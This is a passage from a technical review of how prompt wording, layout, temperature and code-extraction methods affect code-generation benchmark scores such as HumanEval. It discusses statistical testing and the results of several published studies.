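HumanEval has only 164 problems, so even a score from deterministic answers is uncertain as an estimate of how the model would do on other problems of the same kind. For a score of 90%, the usual 95% margin is

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{164}} \approx 0.046$$

or about 4.6 percentage points in each direction. If two models had each answered a different set of 164 problems and both scored around 90%, the margin for the difference between them would be about 6.5 points.

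A comparison between an original prompt and a variant can be more precise because both use the same problems. Only problems that pass with one prompt and fail with the other help show which prompt is better. If the new wording were no better or worse overall, each change in result would be as likely to be a gain as a loss.

Suppose a variant causes 12 losses and 1 gain. The probability of a split at least this uneven in 13 coin tosses, in either direction, is 2 × (1 + 13)/2¹³, or about 0.003, so chance is a poor explanation for the lower score. With 21 losses and 15 gains, the probability is about 0.4, and chance could easily explain the difference. This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results.

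The test requires the numbers of losses and gains, not just the size of the drop. A variant with 21 losses and 15 gains lowers a HumanEval score by 6 problems, or 3.7 points. A variant with 6 losses and no gains lowers it by the same amount, but the probability in that case is only 0.03. Readers can't distinguish these cases when a study reports only the two scores.

A result of 0.4 also doesn't mean that the wording had no effect. Results changed on 36 of the 164 problems (21 losses and 15 gains), and the test shows only that the losses don't clearly outnumber the gains. To find out whether the wording caused the flips, an evaluator can run the original prompt twice and count how many problems flip between the runs. That count may be well above zero, as GPT-5.4's varying results on HumanEval+ suggest.

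Testing many variants also raises the risk of false positives. If none of 20 variants has any real effect, on average one will still have a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05. A simple correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0025 here. The variant with 12 losses and 1 gain would then narrowly miss significance.

#### Temperature and repeated runs

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At zero, decoding is greedy and the same prompt should produce the same program. This makes prompts simpler to compare, but it can exaggerate small effects. If a model is almost equally likely to write a correct or an incorrect program, a trivial edit to the prompt may change the result from a pass to a fail. Several runs at a higher temperature might show that the pass rate on that problem fell only from 55% to 45%.

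Pan and colleagues tested whether template effects persist despite this randomness. They ran ten models on the CRUXEval task of predicting a function's output, at five temperatures from 0.2 to 1.0, and repeated each setting five times. They used an analysis of variance, which compares the differences between group averages with the variation between repeated runs. Both the template and the temperature had a statistically significant effect for every model, and the template's effect was similar across temperatures.

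They concluded that temperature matters more, because its test statistic, *F*, was larger for every model. But *F* averages a factor's effect over its independent comparisons, of which there are 4 for five temperatures and 99 for a hundred templates. Multiplying *F* by these numbers shows that, if the analysis included all 100 templates, the template accounted for more of the total variation than temperature did in three of the ten models (CodeGemma-7B, CodeQwen-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B).

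### A hundred templates on eight coding tasks

The main experiment by Pan and colleagues covered eight tasks, each with its original template and 99 edited versions. Two tasks come from CRUXEval and involve predicting a function's input or output. Four come from TestEval, where the model writes tests for a program. The last two, from the Java benchmark CoderUJB, are detecting defects and writing tests from issue reports. None of the eight requires a model to write a function from a description, so the results do not show how much HumanEval scores would change.

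The ten models were open ones with 6.7 to 34 billion parameters. For each of the 80 pairs of model and task, Pan and colleagues calculated a z-score, the distance between the original template's score and the mean of all 100 templates, measured in standard deviations:

$$z = \frac{x_{\text{original}} - \bar{x}}{\sigma}$$

The distance was greater than 1 in 24% of the pairs, which Pan and colleagues regard as substantial variation. But if the scores followed a normal distribution, the distance for a template picked at random would be greater than 1 in about 32% of cases. So the original templates were, if anything, slightly more typical than a random choice.

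The z-score is also a poor measure of prompt sensitivity, because dividing by σ removes the size of the variation. A model whose scores range over half a point can have the same z-score as one whose scores range over thirty. They also concluded that a model's ability does not reliably predict its sensitivity, because the correlation between z-score and average performance ranged from −0.40 to 0.71 depending on the task. That may be true, but the conclusion is based on a number that doesn't measure how much the scores varied.

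#### Gains from the best template

Pan and colleagues' other measure does reflect size. In 39% of the pairs, the best template scored more than 10% above the original in relative terms (a rise from 40% to 44% is a 10% gain). Some tiny edits had large effects. Putting the header "Program under test:" in capitals raised CodeGemma-7B's result on one test-writing task from 0.25 to 0.38. On another, changing "Your test method should begin with:" to "Initiate your test method with:" lowered CodeLlama-13B from 0.78 to 0.46, a drop too large to dismiss as noise on 100 problems. The same change raised Mistral-7B from 0.50 to 0.55.

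Many of the smaller gains are less convincing, because the highest of 100 noisy scores is almost always too high. If the noise is normally distributed, the highest score is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. For example, a model that guesses the answers to 100 two-choice questions will average 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points, so its best score in 100 attempts will be around 62% or 63%, a relative gain of 25% from luck alone.

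Defect detection is close to this case. It has two possible answers and 100 problems, and scores lie between 0.42 and 0.58 in the examples Pan and colleagues give. Nine of the ten models gained more than 10% from the best template on this task, with gains of up to 42%. About two thirds of all the gains above 10% occurred either on defect detection or with two sensitive models, Mistral-7B and CodeGemma-7B.

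A smaller experiment with GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 supports the same conclusion. Pan and colleagues used ten templates per task, favouring edited templates that had changed the open models' scores most. On the CRUXEval and TestEval tasks, the best template improved on the original by at most 4.2%. Only the two CoderUJB tasks showed large gains, including one of 116% for the DeepSeek model.

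#### Do rankings change?

Someone choosing between models may care less about the scores than about their order. Kendall's *W* measures how far different templates agree on that order. With *m* templates and *n* models,

$$W = \frac{12S}{m^2(n^3-n)}$$

To find *S*, the evaluator adds up each model's ranks over all templates, subtracts the average total from each model's total, and sums the squared differences. Suppose two templates rank three models in the same order and a third template swaps the last two. The rank totals are 3, 7 and 8, so *S* is 14 and *W* is 0.78. *W* ranges from 0 for no agreement to 1 for complete agreement, and Pan and colleagues call values of 0.85 or more strong.

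| Task | All 10 models | 3 CodeLlama models | 2 Llama 3 models | 2 Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRUXEval, input | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| CRUXEval, output | 0.90 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TestEval, overall | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| TestEval, line | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| TestEval, branch | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| TestEval, path | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| CoderUJB, defects | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.23 |
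| CoderUJB, tests from issues | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.06 | 0.71 |

The ranking of all ten models was fairly stable on every task except defect detection, where the models may have been close to guessing. Pan and colleagues attribute the stability to large performance gaps between models of different designs and generations. The gaps within a model family are often smaller, and rankings there changed more.

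For two models, however, *W* can look low even when most templates agree, because it is the square of the difference between the shares of templates that favour each model. A value of 0.49 means that about 85 of the 100 templates put the same model first, and 0.06 means a split of about 62 to 38. Such a split may also be accurate, because two equally good models have no true order for the templates to agree on.

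Pan and colleagues also examined whether the same templates work best for different models. For each pair of models, they divided the number of templates in both models' top 20 by the number in at least one. The averages ranged from 0.11 to 0.21 across the tasks, which they describe as poor overlap.

Two random lists of 20 from 100 templates share 4 on average, which gives an overlap of 0.11 (4 of 36 distinct templates). Two tasks are at this chance level, and the others are above it. At 0.21, two models share about 7 of their top 20 templates. Models share some preferences on most tasks, but not enough for one model's best template to be a safe choice for another. Noise in the scores would also hide part of any real overlap.

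### Averages, best prompts and estimates

If a score depends on the prompt, one response is to score each model on many prompts as a matter of routine. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, made the case for this with 20 language models, 39 tasks and thousands of paraphrased instructions. They proposed three scores for different purposes:

- The maximum over all prompts suits a developer who will build one fixed prompt into a product and can search for the best one.
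- The average suits the maker of a model, who doesn't know how people will phrase their requests.
- A combined score, for platforms with many uses, multiplies the maximum by 1 minus the gap between the maximum and the average.

In the invented table, the maximum is 0.80 and the average over all four versions is 0.70, so the combined score is 0.80 × 0.90, or 0.72. The choice of score can matter a lot. On a task about rhyming words, Falcon-Instruct-7B and Vicuna-13B shared the highest maximum, 0.74, but averaged only 0.17 and 0.15.

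When reporting a model's maximum score across prompts, Mizrahi and colleagues advise confirming the winning prompt on new samples of the task. This removes the inflation from picking the highest of many noisy scores. On HumanEval, an evaluator could choose the best template on 82 of the problems and report the model's score with that template on the other 82.

They also found that manually removing the faulty paraphrases, which made up 10% to 16% of the total, barely changed the model rankings. A faulty prompt tends to hurt every model, so it has little effect on rankings, but it can still distort a measured drop in one model's score.

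The evidence for multi-prompt evaluation is old and comes mostly from outside programming. The main experiments used models such as Flan-T5, Alpaca and Vicuna, and a smaller experiment included models up to GPT-3.5-Turbo. Most of the tasks were language puzzles and multiple-choice questions, and none was HumanEval. Each prompt in the main experiments ran on only 100 samples, so a single score near 50% had a margin of error of about 10 points.

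#### Estimating scores that nobody has measured

Testing 100 templates on all of HumanEval takes 16,400 programs per model, even with one program per prompt. PromptEval, the method that Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, introduced, runs a small fraction of these combinations and estimates the rest. In its simplest form, it gives every template *i* a quality θ and every problem *j* a difficulty β, and assumes that

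$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \beta_j)}}$$

When the template's quality equals the problem's difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of success. If the quality is one unit higher, the chance is 73%. The evaluator spreads the tests evenly over templates and problems, fits the qualities (θ) and difficulties (β) to the results, and uses the formula to estimate the chance of success for untested combinations. More elaborate versions predict θ from features of the template's text, such as its line breaks and colons, so that results from one template inform the estimates for similar ones.

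The output is an estimated distribution of scores over all the templates. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest reading the median as typical performance, the 95% quantile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5% quantile as what an inexperienced user might get. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, they estimated these quantities for 100 templates using about as many tests as two ordinary single-prompt evaluations. The median took the fewest tests to estimate, and the extreme quantiles took more.

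For HumanEval, two single-prompt evaluations would require 328 programs instead of 16,400. However, Maia Polo and colleagues did not test PromptEval on any code-generation benchmark. The formula also assumes that a better template is better for every problem, so if a model solves a problem only with the worse template, the formula treats that result as random. PromptEval is therefore better suited to estimating how overall scores vary than to finding the problems on which a particular wording fails.

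Their MMLU data also show that the choice of template matters more on smaller tests. Averaged over all 57 subjects (about 14,000 questions), scores changed relatively little between templates, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first with every one. Within single subjects, which have about 250 questions on average, more than HumanEval has, the gap between the best and worst template was around 10 points for most models.

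### Distance to failure

A robustness score can also measure how much of a prompt has to change before the model writes a program that behaves differently. Paul and colleagues estimated this for 900 Java tasks, 600 from textbooks and 300 from real use. They replaced up to five words in each description with words close to the originals in GloVe, a model of word meanings, which produced 236 paraphrases per task on average. They tested the nearest paraphrases first and stopped when the model's program behaved differently from the one it wrote for the original description.

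For each task, they recorded the distances of the first failing paraphrase and the last successful one before it. They needed both because words change in whole steps, so there may be no paraphrase between the two distances. They averaged each distance over all tasks to get the model's robustness scores.

Paul and colleagues report that, on average, a model fails once two or three words have changed. Their paper dates from November 2026, but they tested Llama2-13B, Codex, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Falcon, all from 2023 or earlier, so the figure may not hold for current models. It also depends on how they sorted the paraphrases. When they sorted them by the number of changed words, and so tried single-word changes first, the average at failure was 1.1 to 1.4 words.

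Some of these failures may be reasonable responses to a different or meaningless request. In one sample paraphrase, a task about replacing a character in a text asks the model to replace a "protagonist". Paul and colleagues kept such prompts because people also choose wrong words, but this means that their scores combine sensitivity to wording with tolerance of errors. They also compare each new program with the model's own first program, so if the first one was wrong, a paraphrase that leads to a correct program counts as a failure.

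The method distinguishes some models better than others. Gemini Pro 1.0 was the most robust on most of the ten distance measures, but its lead over Codex was statistically significant on only one. The pattern across tasks was clearer, with models failing at shorter distances on more complex tasks and on advanced topics such as multithreading.

The search needed only 14 or 15 queries per task on average, so it takes little compute. But a model with a constant 7% or 8% chance of failing on any paraphrase, near or far, would take about that many queries to fail. The scores alone therefore don't show that larger changes are more likely to make a model fail. An evaluator could check by testing the same paraphrases in random order. If distance matters, the model should take more queries to fail when the nearest paraphrases come first than when the order is random.

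## Changing the layout and instructions around the problem

HumanEval supplies the problems, but each evaluator decides how to present them to a model. A chat model needs an instruction and software to extract code from its response. The evaluator may also add a system message or convert the problem to another data format. Most of these choices don't change which programs are correct.

### Raw code or a chat request

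Some evaluators still send the raw prompt and let the model continue it, as OpenAI did with Codex. *ECHO* (2026), a paper on faster text generation, does this for HumanEval but puts the questions from two other benchmarks into a chat template, which uses special markers to divide the text into turns. The template may start with a system message that sets general rules for the conversation. The user's request comes next, followed by a marker after which the model begins its reply.

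The leaderboard for BigCodeBench, a harder benchmark whose tasks require many Python libraries, includes both models that answered in a chat setting, which it marks with a symbol, and models that continued the code directly. It also marks runs without response prefilling. With prefilling, the evaluator writes the start of the reply and the model continues it. If that start opens a code block, the code is easy to find, but the model can't reason in writing first.

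A chat request needs an instruction, and evaluators word it differently. The table below compares two templates. One is from the *HumanEval* page in the documentation for EvalScope, an evaluation tool. The other is from *OpenCodeInterpreter* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which used it to test a family of coding models.

| Part | EvalScope | Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | None | "an exceptionally intelligent coding assistant" |
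| Section markers | None | `@@ Instruction` and `@@ Response` |
| Request | "fully implement the function described" | "complete the function", without modifying the given code |
| HumanEval prompt | Pasted in after the request | Inside a marked code block, before the request |
| Form of the reply | Only the code for the function | All completed code in one code block, with a sample of the format |
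| Extraction | From a marked code block, if there is one | With EvalPlus's clean-up tool |

Both templates contain the same HumanEval prompt, but their instructions can lead to different replies. EvalScope's template includes an instruction to return only the function, so a model that follows it strictly will omit the `List` import that the signature of HumanEval/5 needs. If run by itself under Python 3.11, the version in EvalScope's sandbox, that reply would crash before the first test. Zheng and colleagues' template includes instructions to "do the completion only" and to return "all completed codes". A reply could therefore contain the whole function or just its body, and the extraction software has to handle both.

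Researchers sometimes choose a prompt format after seeing which one scores higher. *Training Language Models on Synthetic Edit Sequences Improves Code Synthesis* (2024) tested models on HumanEval in two formats, the original docstring and an equivalent request in ordinary language, and reported the better score for each model. This avoids penalising a model for an unfamiliar format, but scores in the same table may come from different prompts, and the higher of two noisy scores tends to be slightly too high.

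Such choices made a large difference to early models. In *Piloting Copilot, Codex, and StarCoder2* (2022), the best combination of prompt variation and temperature raised Codex's pass@1 on HumanEval from 22.4% to 52.7%. Part of that gain came from temperature, and part probably from picking the best of many combinations. Given 100 attempts per problem, Codex had already solved 98.8% of the problems with the unaltered prompt, so the changes mainly affected how often its first attempt was correct.

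### System messages and combined constraints

*An Empirical Study on the Effects of System Prompts in Instruction-Tuned Models* (Cheng and Mastropaolo, 2026) tested five system messages on four models in Python and Java. The shortest message calls the model a highly skilled code generator and asks for an executable method. Each later message adds one rule to the previous one: follow the signature, handle invalid inputs, think step by step in private, and cover enough edge cases to pass all unit tests. Across 360 configurations, adding rules did not steadily improve correctness, and the system message affected Java results more than Python results.

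The rule about invalid inputs changes the task as well as its presentation. It calls for exception handling "as appropriate", so a model might write code that raises an error where the tests require an ordinary return value. An evaluator who adds such a rule to HumanEval can't attribute a lower score to prompt sensitivity alone.

Real prompts often combine several additions. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* varied three of them on HumanEval+: the format of the reply (free, JSON or XML), a persona, and language about urgency, up to a production outage that threatens the programmer's job. With three levels each, there were 27 combinations, which the researchers ran on five OpenAI models. They compared each triple combination with the sum of its separate effects:

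$$I = Y_{\text{actual}} - (Y_{\text{base}} + \Delta_{\text{format}} + \Delta_{\text{persona}} + \Delta_{\text{urgency}})$$

Here *Y* is a pass rate, and each Δ is the change that one addition causes on its own. If JSON alone lowers the score by 2 points, the persona has no effect and the urgency raises it by 1 point, the expected change is −1. If the score instead falls by 10 points, the interaction *I* is −9.

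For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, combining constraints lowered the score by 3 to 12 points more than expected from their separate effects. The largest interaction was −12.2 points, for GPT-4o-mini with JSON, an expert persona and moderate urgency. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini were resistant to the effect, and o3-mini, a reasoning model, scored higher when it had to answer in a structured format.

The sizes of these interactions are uncertain. The −12.2 is the most extreme of 40 (eight triple combinations for each of five models). A model's eight interactions also share a baseline score, and because each Δ is a difference from that score, it counts twice in the expanded formula. If the baseline were 2 points too low, all eight interactions would be 4 points too low, so their agreement in direction is weaker evidence than eight independent results would be.

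### BigCodeBench's Complete and Instruct versions

BigCodeBench presents each of its 1,140 tasks in two ways. In the Complete version, the model continues code from a long, structured docstring. In the Instruct version, it receives a short request in ordinary language. The leaderboard describes Complete as a test of whether models are good at coding, and Instruct as a test of whether they understand what people want.

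The Complete and Instruct versions differ in content as well as format, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of format. According to Inspect Evals' *BigCodeBench*, the documentation for another implementation, the Complete prompt contains examples that the Instruct prompt lacks. That implementation therefore always uses the Complete prompt, with a chat instruction in front of it. The instruction is nearly the same as EvalScope's for HumanEval, but also tells the model to include the import statements.

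A lower score on Instruct could thus come from the chat request, the change of layout or the missing examples. Two intermediate versions would separate these causes. The first is the prompt that Inspect Evals uses, which puts the full docstring inside a chat request. The second would be a request in ordinary language that keeps every detail and example. The change in score from Complete to the first version would show the effect of the chat request, the change from the first to the second would show the effect of layout, and the change from the second to Instruct would show mainly the effect of the missing information.

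BigCodeBench can also repair incomplete replies. EvalScope describes an option called `calibrate` that puts the task's opening code before the model's reply so that the function signatures match. The BigCodeBench leaderboard ranks models by calibrated scores. Scoring the same replies with and without this step would show how many failures came only from missing opening lines.

### JSON, Markdown, YAML and plain text

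A more direct test of layout keeps the content and changes only the data format. He, Rungta and colleagues (2024), in *Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?*, did this with four OpenAI models. Their prompts had five parts: a persona, instructions, examples, a description of the output format and the user's request. In plain text these parts ran together. Markdown put each one under a heading, while YAML and JSON, two formats for structured data, gave each one a named field. These are the pass@1 scores on HumanEval, in percent:

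| Model | Plain text | Markdown | YAML | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 40.2 | 54.3 | 42.7 | 59.8 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-16k | 37.2 | 48.2 | 37.2 | 57.9 |
| GPT-4-32k | 76.2 | 75.6 | 68.3 | 22.0 |
| GPT-4-1106 | 82.9 | 86.6 | 85.4 | 86.6 |

GPT-3.5-turbo solved 98 problems in JSON and 66 in plain text. For GPT-4-1106, the newest of the four models, the best and worst formats were six problems apart, with a p-value of 0.055. But He et al. chose which formats to compare after seeing the results and then used a one-sided test, which makes the p-values too small. The evidence that format affected GPT-4-1106 is therefore weaker than a p-value of 0.055 would normally indicate. The 32-problem gap for GPT-3.5-turbo is too large to be explained by this choice of test.

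In the most dramatic result, GPT-4-32k fell from 125 solved problems to 36 when the prompt was in JSON. He and colleagues read the replies and found that the model usually reasoned about the problem in plain text and then stopped without writing any code. So the low score doesn't show that JSON made the model write worse programs. The template they print is for a different task, and it asks for a chain of thought before the final answer. If the HumanEval template did too, GPT-4-32k followed only the first half of the instruction.

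They conclude that larger models are more robust to format, but GPT-4-32k's HumanEval results are an exception. They measure robustness as the average distance of the four scores from their mean, divided by that mean, so a lower value means greater robustness. On HumanEval, the value is 0.32 for GPT-4-32k, 0.16 for GPT-3.5-turbo and 0.01 for GPT-4-1106.

Other parts of the set-up may have lowered the scores in every format. Zheng and colleagues report a score of 72.6% for GPT-3.5 Turbo on HumanEval, almost 13 points above the best result here, and Liu and colleagues measured 88.4% for GPT-4 in 2023, though the model versions may differ in both cases. If many of GPT-3.5-turbo's failures were also unfinished or badly formed replies, the 20-point gap between JSON and plain text is weaker evidence about its programming ability than it seems.

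#### PromptResponse

Thureck and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-4o in July 2025. They split each HumanEval prompt into its parts and kept the original words, including the spelling mistakes. In their JSON layout, HumanEval/5 looks roughly like this:

```json
{
  "function": "intersperse",
  "imports": "from typing import List",
  "helper_function": "",
  "signature": "intersperse(numbers: List[int], delimeter: int) -> List[int]",
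  "description": "Insert a number 'delimeter' between every two ...",
  "note": "",
  "examples": [
    {"input": "[], 4", "output": "[]", "comment": ""},
    {"input": "[1, 2, 3], 4", "output": "[1, 4, 2, 4, 3]", "comment": ""}
  ],
  "variables": "",
  "constraints": ""
}
```

Every problem has the same fields, even if some are empty, which removes HumanEval's internal inconsistencies. Thureck and colleagues also made Markdown and YAML versions, and a fifth version in which Mistral-7B, a small language model, rewrote the docstrings to make them clearer. They ran GPT-4o ten times on each prompt at its default settings, for a total of 8,200 replies. They described it as a Python expert in the system message, and in the request they asked for only the function and its imports.

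| Version | Mean pass rate | Problems solved 10 times out of 10 | Problems never solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | 90.1% | 79.9% | 4.9% |
| Markdown | 89.0% | 78.7% | 4.9% |
| Original | 88.6% | 75.0% | 3.7% |
| YAML | 87.3% | 73.2% | 5.5% |
| Rewritten by Mistral-7B | 74.8% | 63.4% | 18.3% |

The gains from JSON and Markdown over the original were not statistically significant, while the rewritten version was significantly worse (p = 0.002 against JSON). The test treated the versions as if they contained different problems, so it could have missed a small effect that a paired test would detect, but the gap between JSON and the original is only 1.5 points, or about two and a half problems. GPT-4o's scores on the four layouts that kept the original wording were within 3 points of each other, whereas GPT-3.5-turbo's scores in the earlier study spanned 20 points.

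JSON made GPT-4o's replies more uniform. The model wrote the same text all ten times for 26 problems in JSON, compared with 14 in the original layout. JSON also increased the number of problems the model solved on every attempt and, slightly, the number it never solved. Part of JSON's effect was therefore to make results steadier, which barely shows in the average.

Mistral-7B changed the descriptions themselves in the rewritten version, so that version tests something other than layout. Thureck and colleagues, who checked only a sample of the rewrites, suggest that the new wording suited Mistral's model better than GPT-4o. A simpler explanation is that some rewrites altered the task, in which case one would expect GPT-4o to fail every attempt at those problems. It failed all ten attempts on 30 of the rewritten problems, compared with 6 of the originals. If it had reliably solved the other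 24 in their original form, those 24 alone would account for the whole drop.

### When the scoring method creates the sensitivity

GPT-4-32k's missing programs show that a score can drop because of the form of a reply. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the prompt sensitivity in earlier research arose in a similar way, because rigid scoring methods marked correct answers as wrong when a new prompt changed the model's phrasing.

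They tested seven models on six benchmarks, none of which involves running code, with 12 templates that GPT-4o had paraphrased. Where possible, they scored each benchmark in two ways. The usual automatic method compares the probabilities that a model gives to the answer options in multiple-choice questions, and extracts answers to open questions by fixed rules. For the second method, Gemini 2.0 Flash read the question, the correct answer and the model's reply, and judged whether the reply matched the correct answer.

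On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under the automatic method, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The ranking of the four open models was also much more stable with the judge, as the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 under the automatic method to 0.92.

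Misread answers don't explain all of this difference. The two methods test different behaviour as well as scoring it differently, because the model writes no reply when evaluators compare option probabilities. Still, the result shows that a large spread in scores can disappear when the model answers in its own words.

Mathematics is a closer parallel to code. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, the automatic method simplified each answer and checked whether it was equivalent to the right one. Its results were about as stable as the judge's, with rank correlations of 0.959 and 0.965 respectively. Unit tests similarly accept any program that behaves correctly, however it is written. Once the right code reaches the tests, the problem Hua and colleagues describe should mostly disappear.

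Their human check also limits the claim that sensitivity is an artefact. For each benchmark, people marked one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. They gave all 12 answers the same verdict for 73% of the questions overall and for 68% on MATH. So for about a quarter of the questions, whether the answer was correct depended on the template, although the average scores barely changed. On HumanEval, too, the average could stay stable while the results on many individual problems change.

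Some of those flips can occur without any visible change to the prompt. In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) kept the text of HumanEval prompts the same but changed how it was split into tokens, the pieces that a model processes. OLMo-2 7B Instruct then solved some problems that it had failed with the usual split. It always chose the most likely next token, so random sampling doesn't explain the difference. A new layout also changes the tokens, so a few flips between JSON and Markdown are weak evidence that either format suits the model better.

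### Getting the code out of the reply

For benchmarks that run code, the weak point is the software that extracts the program from the model's reply. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026), this software removes any reasoning text and takes the code from a marked block, even if the reply was cut off before the block was closed. If the reply contains only a function body, the software adds the signature and fixes the indentation. Each step relies on an assumption about how models reply, and a new prompt can make that assumption false.

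JSON replies are especially easy to damage, because a program inside a JSON string must have its line breaks written as `\n`:

```json
{"solution": "def double(x):\n    return 2 * x"}
```

When models return code in JSON, they sometimes write `\\n` instead of `\n` for a line break. The JSON parser turns this into a backslash and the letter n, so Python receives the whole program on one line and rejects it. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* reports that pass rates were close to zero without a correction for this error. An evaluator who missed the error could conclude that asking for JSON destroys a model's ability to program.

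Extraction can also distort comparisons between models. In *CodeTransBenchmark* (2026), which covers translation between programming languages, one simple extraction method failed on the output of the four models that had no special training for code. That method would make a general-purpose model look worse at programming than it is.

#### Checks that expose extraction failures

Evaluators can test the extraction software before running any model. They can put HumanEval's reference solutions into mock model replies, some with an explanation before the code, some in JSON and some with only the function body. Every solution that passes when run directly should also pass after extraction.

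The evaluator should keep the raw replies, as *Beyond Pass Rate* (2026) did, and record how the software found the program in each one. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* describes a pipeline that tries several methods in turn and logs the one that worked. If the last-resort method handles 2% of replies to the original prompt and 30% of replies to a variant, the variant's score should be checked more closely.

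Error messages help locate the problem. A program that runs but returns the wrong value usually contains a logic mistake, whereas invalid Python or an undefined name may mean that the extraction software cut off a line. *Review Beats Planning* (2026) compiles the code after each extraction step, which shows where a valid program became invalid.

These signs can mislead in both directions. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) sorted the messages from Python's parser for two specially trained models and found that an extra closing bracket caused more than 82% of the errors. The models had written the extra brackets themselves, although such a concentrated pattern looks like a software fault. Conversely, a reply may contain a first draft and a corrected version. If the software takes the first, as Thureck and colleagues' software did when a reply had several answers, the result looks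 like an ordinary wrong answer.

The most informative check is to extract the code from the same replies again with a better method and rerun the tests. Suppose a model solves 150 problems with the original prompt and 130 when it must answer in JSON. If the new method leaves the first figure at 150 and raises the second to 148, extraction errors caused 18 of the 20 additional failures. The evaluator has to apply the new method to both sets of replies.

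No extraction method can recover code that the model never wrote, so for replies like GPT-4-32k's, the evaluator could send a second message asking for the program and score that answer separately. If the pass rate then returned to about 76%, the JSON layout would have affected whether the model finished its reply, not how well it could program.

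## Rewording the description and renaming the function

Rewording a HumanEval problem or renaming its function, unlike changing its layout, requires the model to recognise the same task in different words. Researchers have tested typing errors, synonyms, paraphrases, emotional language and new names, and report score drops from almost nothing to 100%. Much of that range comes from how they scored the models, so a reported drop means little without the scoring rule.

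### ReCode's docstring results

Wang and colleagues published ReCode, the first broad benchmark of this kind, in 2022. They applied its changes to HumanEval and MBPP and tested nine models: six versions of CodeGen, two of InCoder, and GPT-J. Even the largest, with 16 billion parameters, solved fewer than a third of the HumanEval problems.

Some failures look like plain misreadings. A HumanEval problem called `truncate_number` asks for the decimal part of a number, so that 3.5 gives 0.5. The largest CodeGen model solved it with `return number - int(number)`. When typing errors turned the request into "Retuxn the decimal pert of the number", the model wrote `return int(number) + (number - int(number))`. This adds the integer part back to the decimal part, so 3.5 gives 3.5.

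The model in this example is CodeGen-16B-mono, a version with extra training on Python. These are its HumanEval results for all ten kinds of docstring change together:

| Measure | Result | Problems out of 164 |
|---|---|---|
| Solved with the original prompt | 30.5% | 50 |
| Solved in every altered version | 12.8% | 21 |
| Robust Drop | 58.0% | 29 fewer than the original 50 |
| Robust Relative | 35.4% | 58 with a changed result in at least one version |

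The model had to pass all 38 altered versions of a problem to get credit for it, which is a harsh standard. Back-translation and the two changes of tense have no random element, so they produce one version each. The other seven kinds of change produce five each.

A user who reworded each prompt once would therefore see a smaller drop than 58%. If each of the 38 versions independently had a 2.3% chance of failing, the drop across all 38 would be about 58%. Real failures tend to fall on the same problems, so the average risk must have been higher than 2.3%, but still far below 58%.

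Rewording also helped on some problems. The table implies that between 15 and 29 of the 58 changed results were gains, where the model failed the original prompt but solved at least one altered version. *From Failing to Passing* (2026), a paper on finding rules for better prompts, treats this as an opportunity, since prompt changes may repair programs as well as break them.

#### One kind of change at a time

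The three kinds with a single version allow an ordinary before-and-after comparison. With the docstring in the past tense, CodeGen-16B-mono still solved 50 problems, losing six and gaining six. With back-translation it solved 40, losing 14 and gaining 4. A split that uneven would occur by chance with a probability of about 0.03, so back-translation probably did some harm.

HumanEval may exaggerate the harm, however. Averaged over the nine models, back-translation lowered the score by 15% on HumanEval but only 4% on MBPP, which has many more problems. HumanEval's docstrings are also longer, which gives the translation software more chances to introduce errors.

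Spelling and spacing errors look much more harmful in ReCode, partly because the model had to pass all five versions. CodeGen-16B-mono's drop was 38% for typing errors and 42% each for random capitals and misplaced spaces. The capitals were also extreme, since ReCode gave each letter a 35% chance of becoming a capital, which produced text such as "WriTe a fUnctiOn to find All woRds". Most raters judged such prompts possible but rare.

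Larger models did not clearly cope better. CodeGen-16B-mono solved 12 more HumanEval problems than the 2-billion-parameter version with the original docstrings (50 against 38), but only one more in every altered version (21 against 20). Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models may be overfitting. Another possibility is that the larger model could only just solve many of the 12 extra problems, so almost any change to the prompt would make it fail some of them.

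### New function names

Renaming the function did less harm than changing the docstring. Wang and colleagues used six kinds of renaming and updated the examples in the prompt to match. CodeGen-16B-mono solved 35 HumanEval problems under every new name, a drop of 30%. Taken separately, the kinds of renaming had these effects:

| Change to the name | Example | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Random capitals | `finD_chaR_long` | 16% |
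| Typing errors | `finf_char_long` | 10% |
| Different naming style | `findCharLong` | 4% |
| Swapped letters | `find_cahr_long` | 2% |
| Different word forms | `found_chars_long` | 0% |
| Synonyms | `discover_char_long` | 0% |

The examples come from an MBPP problem whose function is called `find_char_long`. Each figure again requires a pass in all five versions, except for the naming style, which has only one.

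Odd spelling seems to have affected the model's output more than a synonym did. But all of these names still describe the task, and a synonym keeps nearly all the information the original name gave about it. The results don't show how the model would perform with a neutral name such as `f`, or with a misleading one.

Even a harmless-looking change can break a model's solution to a single problem. When `remove_lowercase` became `removeLowercase`, CodeGen-16B-mono's code converted the whole text to lowercase instead of removing the lowercase letters.

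#### Edits to partial code

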